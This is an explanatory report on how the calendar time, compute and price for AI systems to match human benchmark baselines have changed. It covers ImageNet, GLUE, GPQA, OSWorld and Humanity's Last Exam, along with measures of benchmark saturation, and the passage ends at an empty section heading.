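# How the cost and time AI needs to reach human-level benchmark scores have fallen

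## What counts as reaching human level, and what counts as cost?

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely with standard tests, and they have recorded how well people do on many of them. Over the past decade or so, AI systems have matched human scores on a long series of tests, from image recognition to graduate-level science. Once one system has reached a given score, later systems usually reach it with far less computing and money. How fast these changes look depends on the definitions of "human level", which can refer to very different groups of people, and "cost", which can mean time, computing or money.

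Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, further text, which it handles in short pieces called tokens. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output misses the target. Inference means using the trained model to get answers, such as when somebody asks a chatbot to plan a trip. The developer pays for training once per model, while somebody pays for inference every time the model answers.

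### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the most influential came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010, an annual competition used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Teams trained on the same pictures, and the organisers scored every entry on the same test pictures, which were kept out of training. This made the methods directly comparable, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A system could make five guesses for each test picture, and its "top-5 error" is the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. Language benchmarks work in much the same way. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) combined eight tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage or working out who a pronoun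 refers to, and averaged the results into one number.

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on a benchmark, or an estimate of the score they would get. A human-level score is any score at or above that baseline.

The human baseline on ImageNet is essentially one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the best annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 test pictures with a top-5 error of 5.1%. A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures and got 12.0% of 258 test pictures wrong. Nearly half of those errors occurred because the annotator never considered the right category.

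For GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, the humans were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Nangia and Bowman, in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), paid them about $17 an hour on average, gave each worker 20 practice examples per task and collected five answers to every question in their sample. For six SuperGLUE tasks, the human score comes from the majority vote of five workers on 100 test questions per task, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). A majority vote usually scores higher than the average worker. If five workers each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority gets about 94% right. Other baselines use the average. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), the baseline is the mean share of correct answers from 300 senior medical students,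 six of whom answered each question.

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with free use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Developers now mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The 65% expert baseline comes from the full set and does not apply to Diamond, because Diamond's selection rule favours questions that experts can answer.

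The date when AI reached human level can shift by years depending on which humans it is compared with. The winning ImageNet entry of 2013, with an error of 11.7%, beat the less practised annotator. The well-practised annotator's error of 5.1% was not beaten until February 2015, when Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published a lower one in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which won the competition later that year.) The organisers also tried counting a picture as correct if either annotator had got it right, which lowered the human error to 2.4% on the 204 pictures that both had labelled. The winning entry of 2017 had a lower error still, at 2.25%. These comparisons are rough because the human samples are small, but they date human level on this benchmark anywhere from 2013 to 2017.

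The Microsoft team warned that its result did not show that machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Likewise, any human-level score compares a system with one group of people on one benchmark, and does not show how they would compare on other tasks.

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both pictures and text, and finds that 52 give no baseline. Only one of the other 49 states a time limit for the people who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions. These details matter because baselines vary in quality and in whom they describe.

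Charts that compare many benchmarks usually rescale the scores. For example, Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) sets the human baseline at zero and the first AI score on each benchmark at −100. If the first system scored 60 on a test and humans score 90, a system that scores 75 appears at −50. The chart shows when AI reaches the human baseline, but it doesn't show who the humans were or how much the AI system that reached it cost.

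### Four measures of time and cost

A claim that AI now reaches human level "faster" or "cheaper" may refer to calendar time, training compute, training time or the price of running a model. Any one of these can fall without the others falling.

**Calendar time** runs from the release of a benchmark to the first human-level score on it. GLUE took little more than a year. By early July 2019, the best system scored 88.4 against a human score of 87.1, as Wang and colleagues reported. Calendar time reflects everything that happened in between, including larger budgets and growing interest in the test. It also depends on the starting point chosen. On ImageNet, the Microsoft result came about five years after the first competition, but only about five months after the human score was published.

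**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was the first to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Because this count does not depend on what chips cost or how many run at once, researchers can use it to compare methods from different years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines the "compute efficiency gain" of a new method as the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed for the same capability. With a gain of 3, a developer can reach the old result with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to reach a result that would have taken three times as much with the old method.

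**Training time** is the elapsed time from the start of a training run to its end. It equals the training compute divided by the combined speed of the chips. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, takes about 29 days. With 20,000 chips it would take half as long, if the software could keep them all equally busy. The compute would stay the same, and so would the bill if the developer rented chips by the hour. Training time can therefore fall without any drop in cost. For leading models, the first and largest stage of training still takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

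**The price of running the model**, or inference price, is what a user pays to run the finished model on the benchmark. Providers generally charge by the token, so in *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model read and wrote by the price per token. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that a model OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of 30 cents a question. At that price, one pass through the 198 questions would cost about $60.

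The price per token can be misleading on its own. The OpenAI model in that example is a reasoning model, trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers, and the user pays for those steps. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling even though tokens were getting cheaper, because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell. A low inference price also doesn't mean that training was cheap, since a developer may deliberately spend more on training to get a smaller model that costs less to run.

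### Frontier cost and catch-up cost

Frontier cost is the cost of reaching a score for the first time, and catch-up cost is the cost of reaching that score again with a later system. Figures that Pilz and colleagues collected for OpenAI's language models suggest that the two can move in opposite directions. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2023, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, roughly twenty times as much as GPT-3.

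Pilz, Heim and Brown offer a simple model of why this happens. A developer spends an amount of money *i* on training. The hardware of the day turns the money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the algorithms of the day turn those operations into performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, since chips deliver more operations per dollar and algorithms get more out of each operation. A given level of performance therefore costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. They adapted the idea from earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on the efficient use of data.

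An improvement that lets a university group match last year's best model therefore also lets the richest developers train a better one, provided both groups can use it. The smaller group gains the old capability but doesn't close the gap. The main exception is a task on which the best scores are already near the maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain, and cheaper training mainly helps everyone else catch up.

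So far this assumes fixed budgets, but the largest developers have also spent more each year because additional compute extends their lead. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure came to $433 million in all of 2023, but to almost $10 billion in just three months of 2026, from July to September. That total includes running models for customers as well as training them, so it is not strictly a frontier cost, but it gives an idea of how quickly budgets have grown.

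Inference prices show the same divergence. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Their explanation is that higher scores take more inference, which can outweigh the fall in the price of each unit. If each unit becomes ten times cheaper but one more percentage point on the test takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did, even though the old score now costs a tenth of its former price.

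### Converting between rates of decline

Some studies state a rate of decline as a factor per year, others as a percentage or as a halving time, the time in which the cost of a fixed score falls by half. If a cost falls by a factor *f* per year, then after *t* years it is *f*⁻ᵗ of what it was. Setting this equal to one half gives *t* = ln 2 / ln *f*, where ln is the natural logarithm. In months:

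halving time = 12 × ln 2 / ln *f*

At a fall of 3× per year, the halving time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 7.6 months. At 13× per year, it is 12 × ln 2 / ln 13, or about 3.2 months.

| Factor per year | Fall over one year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 50% | 12 months |
| 3× | 67% | 7.6 months |
| 5× | 80% | 5.2 months |
| 10× | 90% | 3.6 months |
| 13× | 92% | 3.2 months |

Annual price declines of 90% and 92% look almost alike, but after a year the second leaves a buyer paying a fifth less than the first. Percentage declines also compound, so adding four quarterly declines doesn't give the annual one. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. Each quarter leaves 53% of the previous price, so four quarters leave 0.53⁴, or about 7.9%, of the starting price. Dividing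 1 by 0.079 gives about 12.7, which Roodman reports as "13× per year".

The formula uses an annual factor, so a fall over several years must first be converted by taking a root. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200 in four years. The fourth root of 200 is about 3.8, so the halving time was about 6.3 months or a little less. The formula assumes a steady decline, but prices fall in steps when a cheaper model comes out or a provider changes its price list. A halving time of three months is therefore an average over the study period, and a buyer may see no change for half a year and then a large drop in a single day.

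## How long have benchmarks taken to reach human level?

Computers took decades to match the best people at chess and Go. On well-known benchmarks released since 2016, the first human-level score has come between nine months and a little over three years after release. The table lists twelve cases by starting date. Chess and Go have no release date, so their times run from when programs could first beat beginners.

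| Test | Start | First score | Human figure and who set it | First system to reach it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | late 1950s | beginner level | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Deep Blue, May 1997 | about 40 years |
| Go | before 1987 | beginner level | top professionals | AlphaGo, 2016–17 | about 30 years or more |
| Switchboard (speech) | 1992 | no comparable score | 5.9% of words wrong; professional transcribers | Microsoft, October 2016 | about 24 years |
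| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1998 | 0.7% error | about 0.2% error; researchers' estimate | nearly level in 2012, at 0.23% | about 14 years |
| ImageNet | 2010 | 28.2% error | 5.1% error; one practised annotator | Microsoft, February 2015 | about 5 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 (reading) | June 2016 | 40.4% | 82.3%; crowd workers | Microsoft and Alibaba, January 2018 | 19 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 64 to 70 | 87.1; crowd workers | XLNet, by early July 2019 | about 14 months |
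| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 63.4% | 86.8%; crowd workers | iFLYTEK and Harbin Institute of Technology, March 2019 | 9 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8; mostly crowd workers | DeBERTa, December 2020 | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8%; creators' estimate for experts | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 39 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | about 39% | 69.7%; people with doctorates, hired by OpenAI | o1, September 2024 | 10 months |
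| OSWorld (computer use) | April 2024 | 12.2% | 72.4%; computer science students | Agent S, December 2025 | 20 months |

### How firm the dates are

Models took 20 months to beat the human score on SuperGLUE, about six more than on GLUE. Wang and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2019, the month that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also gives. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), which describes a Microsoft language model of that name, the model first beat the human average on 29 December 2020, by 89.9 to 89.8. These original papers contradict two other accounts. The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?* puts the launch in August 2019 and the first score above the human one less than a year later. Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model products, reports that models reached human level faster on SuperGLUE than on GLUE.

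DeBERTa's lead of a tenth of a point came from three of the eight tasks. It was nine points ahead on one of them, which involves picking out every correct answer to a question about a paragraph. People still did better on the other five. DeBERTa also leads, by about 89.9 to 89.1, if the eight scores are combined with a geometric mean, which penalises a system more heavily for one weak task. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) used a geometric mean and put people ahead of the strongest version of DeBERTa by 88.7 to 87.6, but it included two diagnostic tests that the official score leaves out.

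*Human vs. Muppet* reported a human score for GLUE in May 2019, more than a year after the benchmark's release. The best system at the time scored 83.9, and by early July the record had passed the human score and reached 88.4. Much of that rise came from one small task, a set of pronoun puzzles with fewer than 150 test questions. Systems had been stuck at 65.1% on it, no better than always giving the most common answer, until researchers found a way to generate extra training examples and reached 90.4%. GLUE weights its nine tasks equally, so this improvement accounts for 2.8 of the 4.5 points gained.

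Several other dates depend on which human figure one accepts. Microsoft's speech system matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls, when both got 5.9% of the words wrong. IBM then measured a human error rate of 5.1%, which Microsoft did not match until August 2017. On SQuAD 1.1, which asks for a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, systems passed people on exact matches in January 2018, but people stayed ahead until the autumn on the other measure, which gives credit for overlapping words. On MNIST, the gap between error rates of 0.23% and 0.2% is three digits in a test set of 10,000.

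Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page on the lineage of reasoning tests, gives the same release months for MMLU and GPQA Diamond as the table. The human figures for both benchmarks are less reliable than they look. No group of experts sat MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its creators estimated expert performance partly from how the best candidates do in the real exams that some of the questions come from. Google's Gemini Ultra passed that estimate with 90.0%, after sampling 32 lines of reasoning per question. The human figure for GPQA Diamond was set by the same company whose model passed it.

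OSWorld tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, on 369 tasks using a mouse and keyboard on a working desktop. A script then checks the result, such as whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies from the browser. *OSWorld* (2024) measured human performance using students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the programs before. They took a median of 112 seconds per task.

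In December 2025, Simular (2025) announced that its Agent S was the first to pass the human score, with 72.6%. The agent attempted every task ten times, and a separate judging step chose among the attempts. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), which describes the method, gives 62.6% for the same agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 without that step. Dubach's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 72.7% in February 2026, up from 66.3% for its predecessor.

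By then the research group XLANG had revised the test. Its July 2025 version fixed more than 300 problems, including ambiguous tasks and unreliable grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the Opus result comes from the revised version. The human figure dates from 2024, so a lead of a third of a point means little. But the best scores listed by the leaderboard tracker Steel.dev have since reached about 86%, well above the human figure.

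### The chart behind the claim

The idea that AI is passing human baselines ever sooner owes much to one chart. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used it in *Dynabench* to argue that models once took decades to surpass estimates of human performance but now routinely do so within a few years. Contextual AI updated the chart in 2023 with newer language tests, including MMLU, grade-school mathematics problems and programming exercises.

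The chart uses the rescaling described earlier, with the human score at zero. Its starting point is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Contextual AI gives the formula for a later score *X* as:

rescaled score = (*X* − human) / |start − human|

The vertical bars give the size of the gap regardless of its sign. In the earlier example, the first score is 60 and the human score is 90, so a model that scores 84 gets (84 − 90) / 30, or −0.2. This is −20 on the scale from −100 to 0, which means that four fifths of the original gap has closed.

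A point's position depends as much on the two reference scores as on the model. On ImageNet, the reference scores come from the best entry of 2010, which got 71.8% of pictures right within five guesses, and the practised annotator, who got 94.9%. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, got 84.7%, which puts it at −44. It would be at −20 if measured against the less practised annotator, who got 88.0%.

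The slope of a line has the same weakness, because a steep line may reflect a small gap at the start rather than rapid progress. GLUE started about 17 points below the human score, so each extra point moved its line up by about six units. OSWorld started 60 points below, so each extra point would move its line up by less than two.

Our World in Data publishes the same data, up to 2023, but replaces each test's name with the name of an ability broader than what the test measures. It calls SuperGLUE "nuanced language interpretation" and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, "predictive reasoning".

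### Crossing the range from beginner to expert

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, instead splits the history of a task into the time AI took to match an untrained person and the time it then took to match an expert. ImageNet had no score for untrained people, so the group tested five people, drawn from its researchers and their friends. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, according to the group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). AlexNet passed that median in 2012, and a Microsoft network passed the practised annotator in 2015.

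AI Impacts counts from no later than 1998, when an early image-recognition network called LeNet appeared. By that count, AI took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and another 3 to match a trained one. The table above gives five years for matching a trained person because it counts from the first ImageNet competition. The untrained baseline is weak because it comes from only five volunteers, but even the best of them, at 89%, scored only about four points higher than AlexNet. A higher untrained baseline would have made the gap between matching untrained and trained people even shorter.

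In games, the second stage was the long one. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* describes chess programs beating steadily stronger players over about four decades, from beginners up to Kasparov. For Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts beginner level before 1987 and superhuman play in 2017, a gap of more than 30 years. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs also took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in the computer game StarCraft.

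Progress that is slow on average can still be fast at the end. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that within six months, Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one.

Two newer benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, have scores for both non-experts and experts. On MMLU, crowd workers without special knowledge got 34.5%. OpenAI's GPT-3 already scored higher when the test came out, and Gemini Ultra passed the estimated expert score 39 months later. On GPQA, skilled people from outside the field got 34%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark was released, and ten months later o1 passed the experts OpenAI had hired to take the Diamond subset. Models may have passed the non-expert scores before either benchmark existed, so going from non-expert to expert level may have taken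 somewhat longer than these figures. Even so, the times are closer to the three years ImageNet took than to the decades games took.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has become a standard measure of recent progress, but it has no human baseline. It contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize fund.

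Question writers had to test each question on several leading language models before submitting it, and only questions the models failed went forward. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and expert reviewers chose the final set from those. The best score on the full set was 8.0%, by o1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this selection process partly explains the low scores. They attribute the few correct answers mainly to chance, because a model that fails a question once may guess it right the next time.

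Scores then rose quickly. The top score on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a leaderboard from one of the exam's two organisers, was 18.8% in April 2025. In November 2026, 22 months after the exam's release, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model had tools, whereas the 8% came from a model without them, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

It isn't known whether 74.2% is a human-level score. Phan and colleagues describe a gap between the models and the "expert human frontier" but report no human score. IntuitionLabs' *Humanity's Last Exam* notes that the later journal version has no directly measured overall human score either. *ReThinker* (2026), which proposes a method for scientific reasoning, puts human experts above 90% on the exam but cites no test of people as the source of that figure.

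A human baseline would also be hard to define, because a specialist might do very well on questions in their own field but know almost nothing about the other hundred subjects. Answers from experts in each subject could be pooled, but that would compare a model with a large group of people rather than with one person.

### Is the interval really shrinking?

AI has reached human level much faster on recent benchmarks than on early ones. Chess, Go, Switchboard and MNIST took between 14 and about 40 years, and ImageNet took five. The seven benchmarks released since 2016 took a median of 19 months.

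Within those seven, however, the interval has not kept falling. In order of release, they took 19, 14, 9, 20, 39, 10 and 20 months. Seven hand-picked cases are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but they do not support the claim that each new benchmark falls sooner than the last. The increase in difficulty is clearer. SQuAD 1.1 can be answered by copying a phrase from a paragraph, and its human baseline came from crowd workers, whereas GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science and its baseline came from people with doctorates. Reaching human level on a much harder test in a similar time is faster progress.

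Selection could account for part of the fall since the early cases. Benchmark authors may now choose tasks that models can nearly do already, whereas nobody chose chess for that reason. Wang and colleagues kept a task for SuperGLUE only if an automatic metric could score it and public training data existed, and both conditions suit language models. At release, the best system was within 19 points of people.

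Benchmark authors screen out tasks that are too easy. SuperGLUE dropped tasks on which the language model BERT already did well, and expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close. Models started 60 points below people on OSWorld and matched them in 20 months, the same time as on SuperGLUE, so a small initial gap is probably not the main reason for short intervals. Format probably matters more, because most benchmarks still ask for short answers that a program can check, and models may be slower to match people at work that is harder to grade.

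Another reason for doubt is that researchers had often worked on a task for years before it became part of a benchmark. SuperGLUE includes questions from a series of competitions that began in the mid-2000s, as well as pronoun puzzles proposed in 2012. GLUE consists entirely of existing datasets, and 84 of OSWorld's 369 tasks come from earlier benchmarks. ImageNet took at least 17 years rather than five if we count from when work on the task began. The correction is even larger for SuperGLUE. DeBERTa still scored below people on both the competition questions and the pronoun puzzles when it passed the human average, so AI had not matched people on these tasks after about fifteen and eight years, respectively.

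This objection holds for some tests, and it means the chart overstates how quickly AI learned to classify pictures or draw inferences from text. It is weaker for the newest tests. Specialists wrote new questions for GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam required original questions that a web search could not answer. Models had improved generally for years before these tests appeared, but nobody had spent those years working on these questions.

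Lists of benchmarks may also mislead by leaving out the ones that AI has not beaten. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) examined 1,688 vision and language benchmarks, only 66% of which had more than three results at different times, according to The Decoder. The rest have too little history to show whether AI was catching up with people. Kiela and colleagues' chart covers only popular benchmarks, and a test may become popular because systems are making progress on it. An average time to human level is too short if it leaves out the benchmarks AI has not yet beaten.

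One way to reduce this bias is to follow tests that were famous before AI beat them. SuperGLUE, MMLU and OSWorld each drew attention as a hard problem while AI scored well below the human figure, and AI has since passed that figure on all three. This only partly removes the bias, because the number of equally prominent tests that remain unbeaten is still unknown. A sound estimate would select tests when they are released and count each unbeaten test as having lasted at least until now. Listing only tests in current use creates the opposite bias. Makers often replace a test with a harder one once models do well on it, as *OSWorld*'s team did in June 2026, so AI looks further behind than it would on a list of all tests.

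A final difficulty is that the table's rows are not independent. A team that wanted to win at chess had to build a chess program. For GLUE, developers started with a general language model but still trained a copy on each task, using up to 393,000 examples. BERT's score fell from 80.5 to 68.5 when *Human vs. Muppet* limited it to 500 examples per task, while the human workers had seen only 20.

Developers now test a general model on dozens of benchmarks when they release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, reports perfect or near-perfect scores on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, and a new record in computer use. This removes much of the old delay, because no one has to decide that a particular benchmark is worth a research project. The date of a human-level score now depends heavily on when the large developers release models.

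Some of the shorter interval therefore reflects more frequent testing rather than faster learning. The change still matters to users, because one model that passes ten tests can do more than ten programs that pass one each. But ten tests passed by one new model are much weaker evidence of a trend than ten separate breakthroughs. The drop from decades to a year or two is too large for these selection effects to fully explain, but the benchmark histories do not show that the interval is still getting shorter.

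## What is benchmark saturation, and what brings it on?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling and so close together that the scores no longer show which model is better. The ceiling, the highest score a system can realistically get, is often below 100% because some questions have wrong or ambiguous official answers. Models can keep improving after a benchmark saturates, but their scores on it hardly change, so tracking further progress requires a harder test.

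### How saturation differs from human level and from stagnation

A benchmark can stay useful long after a model matches people on it. OpenAI's o1 passed the human score of 69.7% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports later results, in which the five best models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, did not drop GPQA Diamond from its composite Intelligence Index as saturated until September 2026, two years after o1's result.

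A benchmark can be saturated even if it has no human baseline. Nobody has measured one for the whole of Humanity's Last Exam, for example, but we can still check whether its top scores have bunched together.

Stagnation means that the top models have similar scores that are still far from the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to keep them out of training data. The best models scored about 79%, and only 1.1 points separated first place from fifth. A new training method could still lift some models well above the others, and LiveBench would then distinguish between them again, whereas a saturated test leaves almost no room for such a gain.

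When scores stop rising, it is hard to tell whether methods have stalled or the benchmark has reached its ceiling, because the true ceiling is rarely known. On ImageNet, the best system got 91% of pictures right on its first guess in 2021, and the top score rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). The other 9% may have been too hard for the methods of the time, or some of the labels may have been wrong.

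The rates of invalid questions in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) may overstate how many benchmark questions are faulty. They range from 2% to 42% across nine benchmarks, with the highest for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If that is the meaning here, the reviewers found 21 faulty questions in GSM8K, far fewer than 42% of the whole test.

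### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1. For each benchmark they take the five highest scores, written as fractions from *s*₁ (the best) to *s*₅. They then estimate the standard error of the first and fifth scores, which is roughly how far a score would move if the test had drawn a different sample of similar questions:

SE(*s*) = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n*ₑ ), where *n*ₑ = √*n*

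Here *n* is the number of questions. The usual formula divides by *n* itself. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because a few of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and the usual formula would give these almost no error and therefore very low saturation. The next step combines the two errors and divides the gap between first and fifth place by the result:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √( SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)² )

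The index is exp(−*R*²). If the first and fifth models have the same score, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 0.9 or more very high.

Suppose the best model scores 93% and the fifth 91% on a test of 1,000 questions. The effective size *n*ₑ is about 31.6, so the standard errors are 4.5 and 5.1 points, which combine to 6.8. The 2-point gap gives an *R* of 0.29 and an index of 0.92, which is very high. With 100,000 questions and the same scores, the combined error falls to 2.2 points, *R* rises to 0.93 and the index drops to 0.42.

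Akhtar and colleagues report these real cases:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | *R* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.78 | 0.55 |
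| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 1.23 | 0.22 |

LiveBench gets a higher index than MATH-500, even though its best models scored about 79% and MATH-500's scored 98% or 99%, because the formula has no term for the distance to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as level scores near the ceiling, but they treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so the index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

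The square root also makes large tests look less precise than they are. On LiveCodeBench, the 3.9-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors by the usual formula, well above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance, yet the index rates the benchmark as highly saturated. Some extra allowance for error is reasonable because scores also vary with prompt wording and grading method, but the data don't show that the square root adds the right amount.

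When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the usual formula, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in their original band, out of five, but their ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

### Why top scores bunch together

Benchmarks saturate partly because, as models improve, they stop making mistakes on the easy questions first, and those questions then add the same amount to every score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the share of questions that still separate models shrinks as a benchmark ages. On MATH-500, the best model got four questions wrong and the fifth-best got nine, so the order of the top five depended on a few questions.

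Small tests saturate sooner because they need larger gaps between scores to tell models apart. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as an old one. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, a test needs about 210 questions for the gap to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. A fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 2,300 questions, so on a 500-question benchmark only the first improvement would reach that threshold.

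To look for other causes, Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text benchmarks. They drew most from 61 reports by large developers and added others to cover features such as languages other than English. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60, and 0.9 or higher for 14.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Even among those less than 24 months old, 42.9% had reached high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those over 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant, but age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that considered all the features together.

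The other consistent effect in the regression was test size. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to the formula. For the same scores, *R*² grows with the square root of *n*, so a larger test gets a lower index even if the models perform identically on it. Large tests do have a real advantage, but its size can't be determined from this comparison.

Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, but the study included only four of them. About half of all benchmarks were saturated, so one would expect two of the four to be. If privacy halved the risk, the expected number would fall to one, a difference too small to detect with so few benchmarks. Private questions can also make results harder for developers to game, which is why Artificial Analysis raised their weight in its index to 40% in September 2026.

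The evidence on answer format is stronger. The study compared 31 benchmarks that have open-ended answers with 28 that have a fixed set of options. The two groups were of similar age and did not differ meaningfully in saturation, so replacing multiple choice with free text probably does little to delay it.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. ARC-AGI, an expert-written set of visual puzzles, remained unsaturated in the study. Akhtar and colleagues caution that age may explain part of the difference, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average.

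Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's age matters because developers repeatedly tune models against the same fixed test and its questions can leak into training data. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. People also designed the older tests to challenge weaker models, and this simpler explanation would produce the same pattern.

Scores can also bunch together because the leading companies' models are about equally good. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Stanford HAI reports that the top four companies' models were within 25 rating points in March 2026, compared with about 97 a year earlier. A 25-point lead means winning only about 54% of votes. Arena's rating scale has no maximum, so a ceiling didn't push the ratings together, though the voters' questions may be too easy to separate the models.

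### How common are plateaus?

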